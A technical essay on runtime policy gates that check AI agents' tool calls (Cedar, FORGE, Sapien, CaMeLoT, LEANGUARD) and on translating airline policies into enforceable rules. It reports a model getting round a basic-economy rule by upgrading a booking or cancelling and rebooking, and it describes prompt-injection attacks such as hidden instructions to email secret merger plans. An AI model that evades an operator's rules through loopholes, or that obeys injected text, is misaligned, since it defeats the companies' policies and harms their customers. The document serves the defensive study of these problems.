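Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers such a gate for agents that use its cloud. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced the gate's full release in March 2026. The agent's tool calls go through a gateway, which checks each one against the company's policies before passing it to the tool. The policies are part of the gateway rather than the agent's code, so a security team can change them without changing the agent.

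Developers write the policies in Cedar, an open-source language for authorization, which means deciding who may do what. A Cedar request has four parts. In AgentCore, the principal is the user the agent is working for, the action is the tool, the resource is the gateway, and the context holds the tool's arguments and the current time. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* uses the example of a customer service agent for an online shop. Two of its policies, with shortened names, look like this:

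```
permit (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
when { context.input.amount < 500 };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
when { context.input.ordered.offset(duration("90d")) < context.system.now };
```

The first policy permits refunds below $500, and the second forbids refunds on orders more than 90 days old. Cedar allows a request r only if at least one permit policy matches it and no forbid policy does:

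allow(r) ↔ (some permit matches r) ∧ ¬(some forbid matches r)

With only these two policies in force, four possible calls would turn out as follows:

| Proposed call | Permit matches | Forbid matches | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund $120 on a 30-day-old order | Yes | No | Allowed |
| Refund $120 on a 100-day-old order | Yes | Yes | Blocked |
| Refund $700 on a 30-day-old order | No | No | Blocked |
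| Delete a customer's account | No | No | Blocked |

The gateway denies calls by default, so it blocks the last two, which no policy permits. The order of the policies doesn't matter. A team can add a forbid policy without studying all the others, because no permit policy can override it. If the policies block a tool regardless of its arguments, the gateway leaves that tool out of the list it shows the agent.

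One weakness of the forbid policy is that the language model supplies the order date, as one of the tool's arguments. If the model gave a recent date for an old order, the policy would not match, and only a check inside the refund tool could catch the error. Other policies in AWS's article use the customer's membership tier, which comes from a signed login token that the model cannot alter. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *From Intent to Execution Grant* that verifying a decision shows that it follows from its inputs but does not show that those inputs are true.

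### What analysis can prove about the rules

Cedar has no loops and stores nothing between requests. Each policy is a fixed logical expression, so it is quick to evaluate, and a program can translate it into a formula to analyze every possible request at once. No program could do this analysis in every case for a language with unrestricted loops.

The simplest check is whether any request can satisfy a policy. AWS gives the example of a policy that requires a customer's tier to be both "Gold" and "Platinum", where the writer meant "or". The analysis finds that no request can meet this condition. It also finds policies that permit everything, such as one for orders of at least 100 items or fewer than 100. It can also check policies together. If one policy permits refunds below $100 for gold customers and another forbids refunds below $500 for gold and platinum customers, gold customers can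 never get a refund.

To compare an old set of policies with a new one, the program looks for a request that the new set allows and the old set does not. In AWS's example, a policy permits discounts on orders of 50 items or more, except for limited-edition products. Someone changes the exception so that it applies only when the order also exceeds 200 items. An order for 73 limited-edition items would now get the discount, even though the extra condition looks stricter.

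Raman (2026), in *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell*, gives this kind of comparison as one reason NVIDIA is adopting Cedar for OpenShell, its system for confining agents. AWS has since gone further with a new service that uses automated reasoning to block tool calls, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*.

Smith and colleagues thought that entailment, whether the encoded constraints guarantee the requirements, was almost certainly undecidable in general for Remote Agent's planner. Cedar makes part of that question decidable. For example, an engineer can prove that a set of policies never allows a refund of $500 or more. But the analysis covers only what is in the policies. The faulty transmitter rule on Earth Observing One contradicted itself only because the hardware's readings are not valid until the transmitter is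 on. Somebody would have had to supply that fact for a solver to find the contradiction.

### Why one request is not enough for the deletion rule

A first attempt at the deletion rule in Cedar might look like this:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"delete_file", resource)
when { context.input.backup_confirmed };
```

This rule gives no protection, because the language model fills in the tool's arguments and could set "backup_confirmed" to true when no backup exists. The rest of the request contains only the user, the tool and the file name, which are the same whether or not there is a backup.

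In *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) compare two traces that end in the same request. In the safe trace, an agent selects an unreviewed version of a program, records a review, and directs customer traffic to it. In the unsafe trace, the agent skips the review. Any check that considers only the current request must give both the same answer, so it either allows the unsafe trace or blocks the safe one. Applied to deletion, such a check must either let the agent delete files without a backup or stop it from deleting files that are safely backed up.

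A trusted program can supply the missing history as context. Before deciding on a deletion, the gate could ask the backup system which version of the file it holds, then compare that with the current version:

```
when { context.backup.version == context.file.version };
```

This condition also protects edits made after the last backup. But developers have to build a trustworthy source for every fact about the past that a rule depends on.

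The answer can also go out of date if someone edits the file between the decision and the deletion. Wu and colleagues propose that a decision produce a single-use grant for one exact action, and that the system recheck the conditions when the agent uses the grant. They tested the single-use part in 100 trials, each with 32 simultaneous attempts to use the same grant, and exactly one attempt succeeded in each trial.

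AWS took a different approach in August 2026 and had the gateway remember earlier events. AWS's *Temporal policies* describes Dogwood, a language that adds conditions on a session's history to Cedar. In an example from AWS, an agent may transfer money only to an account whose balance it looked up within the past hour. The deletion rule could have the same form:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"delete_file", resource)
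when temporal { formerly within 1h
  Action::"check_backup"::response { output.confirmed_file: context.input.file } };
```

The rule matches the backup tool's response, so the model's statement that a backup exists has no effect. The rule would allow the agent to delete a file that somebody had edited after that response. It would also stop the agent from deleting a file whose backup the tool had confirmed in an earlier session, because a rule can use only the current session's history.

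According to InfoQ (2026), temporal conditions require the gateway to track events, and a decision can take longer as the log grows. Cedar's analysis tools also don't work on these conditions, which is why AWS made Dogwood a separate language. Agents often send several tool calls at once, so a policy that works when calls arrive in sequence can fail when they overlap, such as when an edit and a deletion are under way at the same time.

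Teams can test a temporal policy in a mode that logs its decisions without enforcing them. This is less cautious than Earth Observing One's "shadow" mode, because the agent's calls still run while people examine the rule.

### Rules over a graph of events

A log records the order of events but not which events influenced others. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, built a gate called FORGE (PCAS in the paper's first version) that also tracks influence. FORGE keeps a graph whose nodes are messages, tool calls and tool results. An edge from one event to another means the first may have influenced the second. For instance, when a model writes a message, FORGE adds an edge to it from every message in the history that the model received.

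Developers write FORGE's rules in Datalog, a language for deriving facts from other facts. A rule consists of a conclusion, the symbol ":-" and a list of conditions. One of the researchers' examples blocks an email to an outsider if untrusted text and secret data both influenced it:

```
Tainted(e) :- UntrustedInput(e).
Tainted(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), Tainted(d).
Deny(a)    :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
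```

The second line uses "Tainted" in its own definition, so the label spreads from an untrusted document to every event that depends on it, directly or indirectly. Two similar lines spread the label "HasSecret". Datalog allows this recursion, and evaluation still always terminates. A denial overrides a permission, as in Cedar, and the developer chooses what happens when neither applies.

FORGE could express the deletion rule in four lines:

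```
HasCopy(f) :- Backup(b, f).
Saved(e)   :- Edit(e, f), Backup(b, f), DependsOn(b, e).
Deny(a)    :- Delete(a, f), not HasCopy(f).
Deny(a)    :- Delete(a, f), Edit(e, f), not Saved(e).
```

Backup(b, f) means that tool result b confirmed a copy of file f. The rule blocks the deletion of any file that has no confirmed copy or has an edit that no backup depends on. A backup made before the latest edit is therefore not enough.

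Palumbo and colleagues tried a rule of the same form with a coding agent, which could not publish code until a security scan had passed after every edit. In their demonstration, the agent added a search feature that put users' text directly into a database command, which would let an attacker run their own commands. The code passed its ordinary tests, but FORGE blocked the agent's attempt to publish it, with a message that the edit needed a scan. The agent ran the scan, which found the flaw. It then rewrote the code, which passed a second scan, and published it.

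Extra edges in the graph can only lead to more blocking under the email rule, but under the scan and deletion rules an edge helps to permit an action. Palumbo and colleagues' description of extra edges as conservative therefore fits the email rule but not the other two. Suppose an agent edits a file and then queries the backup system, which confirms that it has last night's copy. The confirmation came after the edit in the same conversation, so the graph contains a path from the edit to the confirmation. FORGE would count the edit as saved and allow the agent to delete the only copy of it. The scan rule avoids this problem because the scanner reads the current code. A sound deletion rule would have to compare file versions, as the Cedar rule with trusted context does.

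FORGE guarantees that an action never runs if the policy denies it, as long as every relevant action passes through the gate and the recorded facts match what happened. A colleague's edit in another program leaves no event in the graph, so it violates the second condition.

### FORGE's experiments

Palumbo and colleagues first tested FORGE against prompt injection. They asked an agent running GPT-4.1-mini to summarise a document that contained hidden instructions to email secret merger plans to an outsider. With only a written warning in its prompt, the agent sent the plans in all five trials. FORGE prevented this in all five trials under each of three policies, and the agent still completed a harmless email task every time. Five trials is a small sample, but FORGE's result follows from its rules rather than from the model's behaviour.

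In another test, five agents together assessed whether drugs were linked to certain health outcomes. They were required to get a supervisor's approval before reading drug labels in a US government database. Across 15 trials without FORGE, the agents read labels 40 times without approval. With FORGE, they never did. They reached the correct answer in all 15 trials with or without FORGE. Blocked calls and retries raised the average time from 59 to 67 seconds.

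A third experiment used τ²-Bench, a set of simulated customer service tasks for an airline and a shop. Three models attempted 164 tasks four times each with FORGE and four times without it. The agents' prompts included the company's written rules in both conditions. FORGE raised the average success rate from 74.7% to 81.5% on the airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on the shop tasks. Almost all of the airline gain came from the 33 of 150 combinations of task and model in which FORGE blocked at least one call, where success rose by 31 percentage points. This is probably because a forbidden change usually ruins the task, while a blocked agent receives an explanation and can try something else. GPT-5.2's airline score rose by 14.5 points, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell by 1.5.

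AgentDojo, a benchmark of office tasks with and without injected instructions, revealed a larger cost. The agent ran an older model, GPT-4o, on 97 harmless tasks and 949 attacked ones, five times over. In every row below, the system also repeated the user's request to the agent after each batch of tool results, which is a simple defence in itself:

| Added protection | Harmless tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
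|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| List of allowed tools for each task | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| FORGE, information-flow policy | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% |
| FORGE, provenance policy | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% |

The information-flow policy blocks any consequential call once the agent has read untrusted text, which makes an agent that reads email nearly useless. The provenance policy checks whether the user requested the effect and where each argument came from. Under this policy, the agent completed almost twice as many harmless tasks with about the same security, but it still failed about a quarter of the tasks it could otherwise do. The two faulty rules on Earth Observing One were over-restrictive on a much smaller scale. The plain list of tools preserved more of the agent's usefulness and still stopped most attacks.

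### Permitted sequences of calls

A list of tools offers no protection when the attacker's goal needs the same tools as the user's task. Sapien, the system by Tiffany and colleagues that has a separate language model write a policy for each task, restricts the order and arguments of the calls as well. Its policies are regular expressions, patterns that describe sequences. A dot means "then", a plus between two calls means "either", and an asterisk means "any number of times". A policy for a task that involves editing a file, backing it up and deleting it could be:

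```
edit_file* . check_backup@b . delete_file(path=PREDICATE(copied))
```

The "@b" stores the result of the backup check. "Copied" is a short Python function that tests whether b confirms a copy of the file. Sapien allows a call only if the trace so far plus that call begins some sequence that matches the pattern. An edit after the backup check doesn't fit the pattern, so Sapien would block it, and the agent could not make such an edit and then lose it by deleting the file. The backup tool would still have to confirm a copy of the latest version.

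To apply a pattern, Sapien turns it into an automaton, a diagram of states in which each permitted call leads from one state to another. Sometimes a call fits in more than one place. Tiffany and colleagues give the example of an agent that must forward an invoice and answer a question from Bob, each after a search of the inbox. The first search could belong to either task, so Sapien keeps both possibilities. When the agent later forwards an invoice, Sapien discards the possibility that doesn't fit.

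Some tasks depend on text the agent has not yet read, such as "do the tasks on my to-do list". For these, the policy contains a gap that the policy-writing model fills after the agent fetches the list. Anyone who can edit the list can therefore influence the policy, but the user has in effect given them that power.

Tiffany and colleagues used a stricter security test than Palumbo and colleagues. They assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent and asked whether the policy permitted any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. Depending on the model, Sapien's policies ruled out 93% to 95% of the 949 attacks on AgentDojo, compared with 83% to 87% for a list of allowed tools. On Toolathlon, a benchmark with longer tasks, the attacks used tools that the task itself needed. Sapien ruled out 65% of the 212 attacks there, and the list ruled out 32%. These figures can't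 be compared directly with FORGE's, which counted attacks that fooled a real model.

With Sapien, agents completed only one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than they did with no policy. The main drawback was the time needed to write the policy, which was 43 to 100 seconds per task on AgentDojo and averaged 148 seconds on Toolathlon. Agents recovered better from blocked calls on Toolathlon, where the tasks are longer. They got past 84% of blocks there within one retry, while on AgentDojo, 11 of the 20 tasks with a blocked call failed, usually because the task required that call.

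Two earlier systems had simpler designs. AgentSpec, introduced in *Customizable Runtime Enforcement for Safe and Reliable LLM Agents*, gives developers a language for writing their own constraints on an agent's tool use and enforces them while the agent runs. Progent checks each call against allow and deny rules with conditions on the arguments. Its rules don't describe sequences of calls, so a language model reads the tool results and rewrites the rules to account for new information. Tiffany and colleagues avoid this step where they can, because tool results may contain an attacker's instructions.

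### Checking the whole plan first

When Remote Agent's planner found no complete plan, the spacecraft did not carry out a partial one. A gateway checks one call at a time, so it can let an agent start a task that the rules will not let it finish. Suppose a customer asks the shop's agent to cancel a $700 order and refund the money. If the policy permits the cancellation, the agent cancels the order, but the gateway then blocks the refund because it exceeds the $500 limit. The customer now has neither the goods nor the money. A planner with the same rules would have found before the cancellation that no permitted plan included both steps.

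Sapien reduces this problem slightly by allowing a call only if the pattern contains some way to continue. However, it can't determine in advance whether the tools will return the results that the later steps require.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks a whole plan before the agent calls any tool. It extends CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design in which one language model reads only the user's request and writes a plan as a short, restricted Python program. A second model, which has no tools, extracts information from untrusted text. CaMeL tracks where each piece of data came from and checks every call during execution. CaMeLoT turns the program into a finite set of states and transitions, then uses a model checker to examine every path, much as Havelund and colleagues did with part of Remote Agent's executive.

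One of its examples involves a security team that requires approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. The agent may spend a long time investigating an alert before it tries to disconnect the computer. If its plan includes no request for approval, CaMeL would detect this only at the end. CaMeLoT finds the path that breaks the rule and prompts the planning model with a description of it to get a corrected plan.

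CaMeLoT writes its rules in temporal logic, where AG means "at every point on every path" and AF means "eventually, on every path". It could check part of the deletion rule with this formula:

AG(delete → check_backup_called)

The formula ensures that the plan checks for a backup before deleting, but not that the check will find one or that it will concern the right file. CaMeLoT leaves CaMeL to handle facts that emerge only during execution, much as Remote Agent's planner would have left the actual confirmation to its executive.

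Whole-plan checks can also enforce rules that a gate cannot. One of the security team's rules requires the agent to resolve or escalate every ticket it opens:

AG(open_ticket → AF(resolve ∨ escalate))

An agent breaks this rule by stopping, so it makes no tool call that a gate could block. Sapien has the same limit, because if an injected instruction leads the agent to give up, the agent makes no forbidden call.

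In a test of seven such rules, CaMeLoT caught all seven plans that the researchers had altered to break them, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers expected this because they chose rules that CaMeL can't easily express. A fairer comparison used the 97 AgentDojo tasks without attacks. For 22 tasks, neither system's plan did what the user wanted. The systems agreed on 59 of the other 75, allowing 42 plans and blocking 17. CaMeLoT allowed nine plans that CaMeL blocked, mostly because CaMeL could use facts available only during execution, such as who could read a shared file. CaMeLoT also blocked seven plans that CaMeL completed successfully. Such false alarms can arise because CaMeLoT ignores the conditions on loops and branches and treats data of uncertain origin as untrusted.

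A whole-plan check also needs a plan, but many agents decide what to do next only after reading the last result. Tiffany and colleagues criticise CaMeL for fixing the course of the task in advance. Zhu and Wang propose checking the plan again whenever the agent changes it. The agent must submit each new or changed goal in a structured form, and a checker confirms that the goal stays within the task the user approved. They tested the system on 96 cases, in 48 of which the plan had drifted from the task. It prevented every violation in those 48 and completed the other 48. A simpler checker that considered the sequence of actions allowed 11 of the violations, because they involved facts outside the sequence, such as outdated approvals. The method works only where people can describe the permitted goals, resources and effects in a finite vocabulary, as a domain model does for a planner.

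### Rules that need judgement

Most of these systems keep the language model out of the final decision. Microsoft's *ADR 0004* (2026), a design record for a toolkit that governs agents, explains that fixed rules give the same answer every time, so engineers can test them and auditors can reproduce their decisions. The rules also take less than a millisecond, compared with tens to hundreds of milliseconds for a model, and keep working when the model is unavailable. AWS argues that developers should treat the agent's own model as untrusted and enforce the rules outside it, because an injected instruction can fool the model.

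Fixed rules cannot cover some of what people care about. Given a reliable backup system, code can check that a copy of a file exists before an agent deletes it, but it can't check that nobody will need the file. Microsoft accepts this limit, and its toolkit leaves such questions to the people who write and review the policies. Other systems use a classifier, a model that assesses a proposed call on one narrow question. EconoTimes' *Check Point Integrates AI Security Checks With Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy* (2026) lists four checks that companies can now add to AWS's gateway, including ones for prompt attacks and personal data.

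One demonstration by Palumbo and colleagues shows both the use and the danger of this. A manager's agent asks a man's personal agent when he is free, and the personal agent's first answer mentions doctor's appointments and stress about work. A rule has a language model check whether the answer gives reasons as well as times. The model finds that it does, so FORGE blocks the answer. The personal agent then rewrites the answer using only the rejected text. It can't access the calendar or messages, so it can remove private details but has no source for new ones. If the model had missed the doctor's appointments, the manager would have read about them.

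Sapien policies can also use a language model to check conditions such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document. The model can only add a restriction. If an attacker fools it, the fixed conditions still ensure that the email goes only to the permitted address, but they don't limit the email's content. When Tiffany and colleagues assumed that every such check had failed, more than 80% of the attacks that remained possible on each benchmark depended on the meaning of text. Their classifier also blocked legitimate work. In one task, a user asked to update a "standing order" for rent, which the bank's system had stored as a one-time payment, and the classifier rejected the change.

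A person could make these decisions, as people do for the flight rules that JPL's checker leaves for review. But an agent can propose calls continuously, and AWS warns that people who must approve too many calls stop paying attention.

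## Turning an airline's written policy into executable rules

A gate can enforce only rules written in a formal language, but companies usually write their rules in prose for their staff. Several research groups have studied how accurately prose rules can be translated into code, often using the same simulated airline.

### The airline test

The airline comes from *τ-bench* (2024), which tests how an agent serves customers under a written policy. A language model plays the customer, and the agent uses tools to look up and change the company's records. The airline's database has 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, according to *CAST* (2026). Six of the agent's 14 tools can change the database, for example by booking or cancelling a flight. A later version, τ²-bench, adds a telecom company to the original airline and shop. *PolicyGuard* (2026) divides the 50 airline tasks into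 24 in which the agent should refuse the customer's request and 26 in which it should act.

The airline's policy lets customers cancel "within 24 hours of booking" and states that "Basic economy flights cannot be modified". The airline's software enforces only some of the policy. It rejects a payment method that is missing from the customer's profile, but the agent must work out how many bags the customer has to pay for. The policy document warns twice that the booking software does not check the cancellation rules, as *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) points out. An agent can therefore break the policy without receiving an error message.

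The test's scoring can also miss violations, because it mainly compares the final database with the expected one. If an agent makes the right change without first asking the customer to confirm it, the agent has broken the policy but can still pass.

### From a policy document to guard code

Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows*, describe a system from IBM Research that turns a policy document into guard code for each tool. Most of the work happens offline, before any customer arrives:

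1. A language model lists the rules that apply to each tool, with the sentences they come from, and splits compound rules into parts.
2. It sets aside any rule that a program could not check before the call, and records the reason for an expert to read.
3. For each remaining rule, it writes examples of requests that comply and requests that don't. Cancelling an economy booking after 18 hours complies, but cancelling an uninsured one after 36 hours does not.
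4. A language model turns these examples into tests, then writes the guard code and revises it until it passes the tests or reaches a limit on attempts.

An expert can review both the list of rules and the code. Each guard runs just before its tool. It can read the tool's arguments and the conversation, and call read-only tools, for instance to check how many seats are left. If the call breaks a rule, the guard blocks it and the agent receives an explanation.

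Both offline steps made errors. The best-scoring model, GPT-4o, found 77% of the policy passages that people had linked to the tools. Its overall accuracy score fell from 0.80 to 0.65 when the researchers added another company's rules to the document. They then ran the guards through 61 handwritten tests. Guards built from a hand-made list of rules passed 82% on average, and guards built from the automatic list passed 75%. Guards failed more often on calls they should have allowed, because mistakes in some of the code stopped it from finishing.

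When Zwerdling and colleagues ran 22 airline tasks ten times each, the guards still raised the average success rate from 45.0% to 68.5%, and the number of tasks in which all ten attempts succeeded rose from 5 to 11. But in all 22 tasks the customer asked for something the policy forbids, so this test would be unlikely to detect a guard that blocked too much. Developers building agents can already try the method with a Langflow component, described in *Policies (Beta)*, that generates these guards from plain-language rules.

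### One clause, several rules

The clause on basic economy looks easy to encode. The agent changes bookings with a tool called update_reservation_flights, and the compiler in *NOMOS* produced a rule equivalent to this:

```
forbid update_reservation_flights
when booking.cabin == "basic_economy"
```

However, the same tool also changes the cabin, which another clause allows even for basic economy customers if they keep their flights. In a sample of recorded runs, the rule would have blocked 15 calls, all for cabin-only changes. The policy permits at least four of those changes. The other 11 may have had faults that the rule did not check for, such as the wrong payment method.

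The researchers had also compared the compiled rules with a handwritten set. The handwritten set also refused all 228 airline calls that the compiled rules refused, because the person who wrote it had made the same mistake. On Earth Observing One, a second layer could similarly repeat an error in the planner's model.

A more accurate rule compares the requested flights with the current ones:

```
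forbid update_reservation_flights
when booking.cabin == "basic_economy"
 and call.flights != booking.flights
```

This version leaves unclear whether the agent may upgrade a basic economy booking to economy and then change the flights, since the booking would no longer be basic economy. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 reports that the model did this during testing. It also cancelled bookings and made new ones, reasoning that this was not a "modification". The test marked these runs as failures because it expected the agent to refuse. However, *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* used a version of the test in which the reference solution to one task upgrades a basic economy booking and then changes its flights.

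At least three rules fit the clause:

| Rule for basic economy | Change only the cabin | Upgrade, then change flights | Cancel, then rebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block every use of the update tool | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed if the cancellation rules permit it |
| Block flight changes while the cabin is basic economy | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed if the cancellation rules permit it |
| Block flight changes on any booking that was ever basic economy | Allowed | Blocked | Allowed if the cancellation rules permit it |

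The right choice depends on the clause's purpose, which the clause does not state. If the airline wants customers to pay for flexibility, an upgrade serves that purpose because the customer pays the difference, unless the agent later moves the customer back to basic economy. If the airline wants its cheapest seats to stay sold, an upgrade defeats the purpose. None of the three rules blocks cancelling and rebooking. To block that, a rule would have to define when a new booking replaces an old one.

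Anthropic stopped the behaviour by stating in the policy that its aim was to prevent every path to a modification. A language model can apply that sentence to a path nobody has thought of, though it may do so wrongly. With a gate, someone has to identify the paths and write a condition that covers them.

### Faulty and missing rules

The policy also requires the agent to get the customer's confirmation before changing a booking, but it is unclear whether one "yes" can cover several changes announced together. In recorded runs of an agent without a gate, *NOMOS* found that 66.3% of the calls that changed airline records broke the policy if every change needed its own confirmation. For the same calls, the figure was 36.8% if one confirmation could cover the batch.

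Some translation errors are easier to detect because they produce rules that cannot work. The *NOMOS* compiler has a language model propose rules, then checks them against the list of tools and their arguments. The checks found this kind of defect in 29 of 79 proposed airline rules and 7 of 53 proposed shop rules. One proposed rule required the agent to authenticate the customer before using any tool, including the two tools that authenticate customers. It was circular in the same way as Earth Observing One's transmitter rule and would have made every conversation fail. In a separate trial without the checks, 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 shop rules could not work. A much larger language model produced some of the same kinds of defects, so the checks are still needed with a better translator.

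A rule can also pass these checks and mean the opposite of the policy. The telecom company's policy requires agents to check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment. The compiler turned this into a ban on requesting payment while a bill is overdue. The researchers found the mistake by replaying the rule against recorded conversations, where it blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs. Earth Observing One's engineers had used old operating records in a similar way. For a new agent, such records come from test runs or from a period of operation without the gate.

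Missing rules are harder to find because they don't block anything. The compiler proposed rules from only six of the eight sections in the airline's policy and eight of the twelve in the shop's. With the gate in place, 40 of the shop agent's 582 record-changing calls still broke the policy. Just over half of these broke one of two clauses that the compiler never encoded, one on where a refund may go and the other on exchanging an item for itself. Only three of the airline agent's 116 calls broke the policy, all through errors in baggage charges.

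Translating a policy into rules carefully by hand can avoid many errors. In *TACT-Bench* (2026), guards that people derived by hand from an assistant's written policy blocked none of the 27 authorised calls that reached them. But the guards could not enforce two requirements, because violations appear only in the dialogue, which the guards don't read.

Automatic translation can also do well on some tests. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, a language model compiled the airline policy into 16 rules that gave the expected answer in 32 of 33 test cases. In *VIGIL*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) compiled the written instructions for agents' add-on "skills" into rules about traces. On 152 labelled runs, their system detected 95.8% of violations, and 89.6% of its alarms were correct. The remaining false alarms, about one in ten, would be a nuisance in an audit but would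 do more harm if they blocked customers' requests.

### LEANGUARD

Lean 4 is a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) used it to write both a gate and its rules. A language model drafted rules from the airline, shop and telecom policies, and people reviewed and corrected them. The final 45 rules for 43 tools cover only the parts of the policies that a gate can enforce. The airline's 14 rules needed 288 lines of code, about half the total.

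LEANGUARD decides on each call with this formula:

allow ↔ (some permit holds) ∧ (every applicable requirement holds) ∧ (no applicable prohibition holds) ∧ (no error occurs)

This resembles Cedar's formula but adds requirements and an error condition. The error condition matters when data is missing. In *NOMOS*, a prohibition lets a call through if the fact it depends on is missing, whereas LEANGUARD blocks the call.

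Rules can also refer to earlier events. "Once" means that something happened at some point before, and "since" means that a condition has held ever since an event. The deletion rule could use the second of these:

delete(f) requires (no edit to f) since (backup of f confirmed)

An edit recorded after the confirmation would then block the deletion, as it would under Sapien's pattern.

LEANGUARD ties each customer confirmation to one exact action and the current state of the records, and allows the agent to use it only once. Under this stricter reading of the policy, the customer must confirm each action in a batch separately.

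When the gate blocks a call, it can return the rule that failed and a hint, such as asking the customer to confirm an exchange. The researchers compared this feedback with a bare refusal, using five Qwen models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. Each model attempted 278 τ²-bench tasks from the airline, retail and telecom domains, once in each condition:

| Model size (parameters) | Success without the gate | Success with bare refusals | Success with feedback | Runs with an executed forbidden call, without the gate | The same, with the gate |
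|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 48.9% | 41.4% | 45.3% | 10 | 0 |
| 2 billion | 68.3% | 66.9% | 72.7% | 8 | 0 |
| 4 billion | 83.8% | 79.5% | 82.4% | 3 | 0 |
| 9 billion | 84.9% | 80.9% | 83.1% | 4 | 0 |
| 27 billion | 77.7% | 75.9% | 71.2% | 3 | 0 |
| All | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% | 28 | 0 |

The 28 runs without the gate contained at least 33 forbidden calls that changed records. The true number is probably much higher, because the researchers could not check confirmations in these recordings. In the runs with the gate, a missing confirmation was one of the most common reasons for blocking a call and occurred in 338 cases. This also helps explain why *NOMOS* found violations so much more often.

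When refusals came without feedback, task success fell by a statistically significant 3.8 percentage points. With feedback, it fell by an average of 1.8 points, which could be chance. That average includes gains of 2.4 points on the airline tasks and 2.5 on the telecom tasks, and a drop of 7.9 on the retail tasks. In a separate test with four attempts per task, the 4-billion-parameter model's retail success fell by 11.9 points.

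Part of the retail loss may come from a limit on how often the agent could modify an order, which was stricter than the shop's policy. The gate blocked 164 calls solely because of that limit and a similar one for telecom. It blocked another 72 because of a fault in how the software handled prices. Together these make up about one in seven of the 1,702 calls it blocked.

The largest model's drop with feedback most likely comes from differences in the simulated conversations. The model solved 43 tasks only in the bare-refusal condition, but in 35 of those tasks, its run with feedback had no blocked calls.

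LEANGUARD can also search for a corrected version of a blocked call. It tries up to 32 small edits to the arguments and returns the first one it can prove complies with the rules. People define in advance which edits count as preserving the user's intent. For example, if a customer has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget and the agent proposes to spend 70 more, the search could reduce the amount to 40 when the task allows it.

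Sankar and colleagues tested this repair only on recordings, so the agents never received the corrected calls. Of 1,613 calls that the rules had blocked, 252 had failed because of their argument values, and the search repaired 88 of these, typically in two milliseconds. In 64 cases the repair directed the refund to the original payment method. The rules provably allow this, but the customer may not want it. A repaired call would still have to pass the normal check, and an earlier confirmation would not cover the new arguments.

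### What the proof covers

Sankar and colleagues proved that their program allows a call exactly when the formula holds for the recorded facts and history. The zeros in the table follow from this proof, as long as every call passes through the gate. Of the three conditions for a correct plan, the proof establishes only enforcement. It does not show that the 45 rules match the written policies, or that the policies capture what the companies want.

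Even the enforcement depends on accurate records. In the experiment, a separate language model read the conversation and decided whether the customer had confirmed each action. It sometimes made mistakes. In one case it recorded an approval but left out the customer's limit on the payment, so the gate applied the confirmation rule correctly to a false record.

To find violations that the formal rules missed, the researchers had the 27-billion-parameter model judge whether any executed call broke the original policy. It flagged 9.7% of the runs without the gate and 6.5% of those with the gate and feedback, where the gate had allowed every executed call. Some of the flagged calls broke requirements that nobody had encoded, such as collecting all the items a customer wants to exchange before making the exchange. Other flags were mistakes by the judge, which lacked facts available to the gate,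 such as a record that a phone was abroad. The 6.5% is therefore not a reliable count of remaining violations, but it shows that the zeros apply only to the formal rules.

People and programs often disagree about what a written policy means. In *NOMOS*, a language model and a program with hand-written rules each judged the same 159 calls from the airline and the shop, a sample that deliberately included many suspected violations. The two disagreed on 77 calls. The researchers attributed 43 of these disagreements to different readings of the confirmation clause. Another 30 came from factual errors by the language model, and three came from gaps in the hand-written rules.

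The test itself also contained mistakes. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark*, a page from a leaderboard for agents, keeps only 26 of the original 50 airline tasks. Some of the rejected tasks had answers that contradicted the policy, such as cancelling a flight that the rules forbid the agent to cancel. *Write Once, Check Many* (2026) found similar problems in a set of compliance labels for τ-bench runs. One label counted a booking from JFK as something the customer had not asked for, because the customer had said "New York".

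### Where the rules come from

A spacecraft's limits come largely from one machine that engineers know well and can test, as Earth Observing One's team did with its camera's heating. But somebody at the airline has to decide whether an upgrade followed by a flight change breaks its policy, because no measurement can settle that, and they may never have considered the question. Flight-rule databases also store the reason for each rule, which engineers can consult when the wording is unclear.

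Companies write their policies for people who can fill gaps with common sense. *NOMOS* introduced a policy for a simulated bank that allowed payments only to recipients the user had named or paid before. When a user asked the agent to pay a bill, the gate refused because the account number appeared only in the bill. A clerk would normally use that number, perhaps calling the company if it looked suspicious. But an exception for bills would have allowed an attack that the rule blocked, in which the attacker puts a false account number in a bill.

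An agent with a narrow job and few tools can come much closer to the spacecraft case. An engineer can work out what each of the airline agent's six record-changing tools might do, much as Remote Agent's engineers could with its 11 activities. *TACT-Bench* used a program to confirm that every tool able to change records had a guard. The violations that remained in *NOMOS* could be traced to a short list of clauses and tools, so engineers could add most of the missing rules.

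This reply is convincing for hazards that depend on a known tool and a recorded fact, such as refunding the wrong card. It is weaker for the basic economy clause, where there were few tools and the difficulty was working out the airline's purpose. A company can reduce that difficulty by deciding such cases and writing down the answers. This is easier for one airline's bookings than for everything an office assistant might do.

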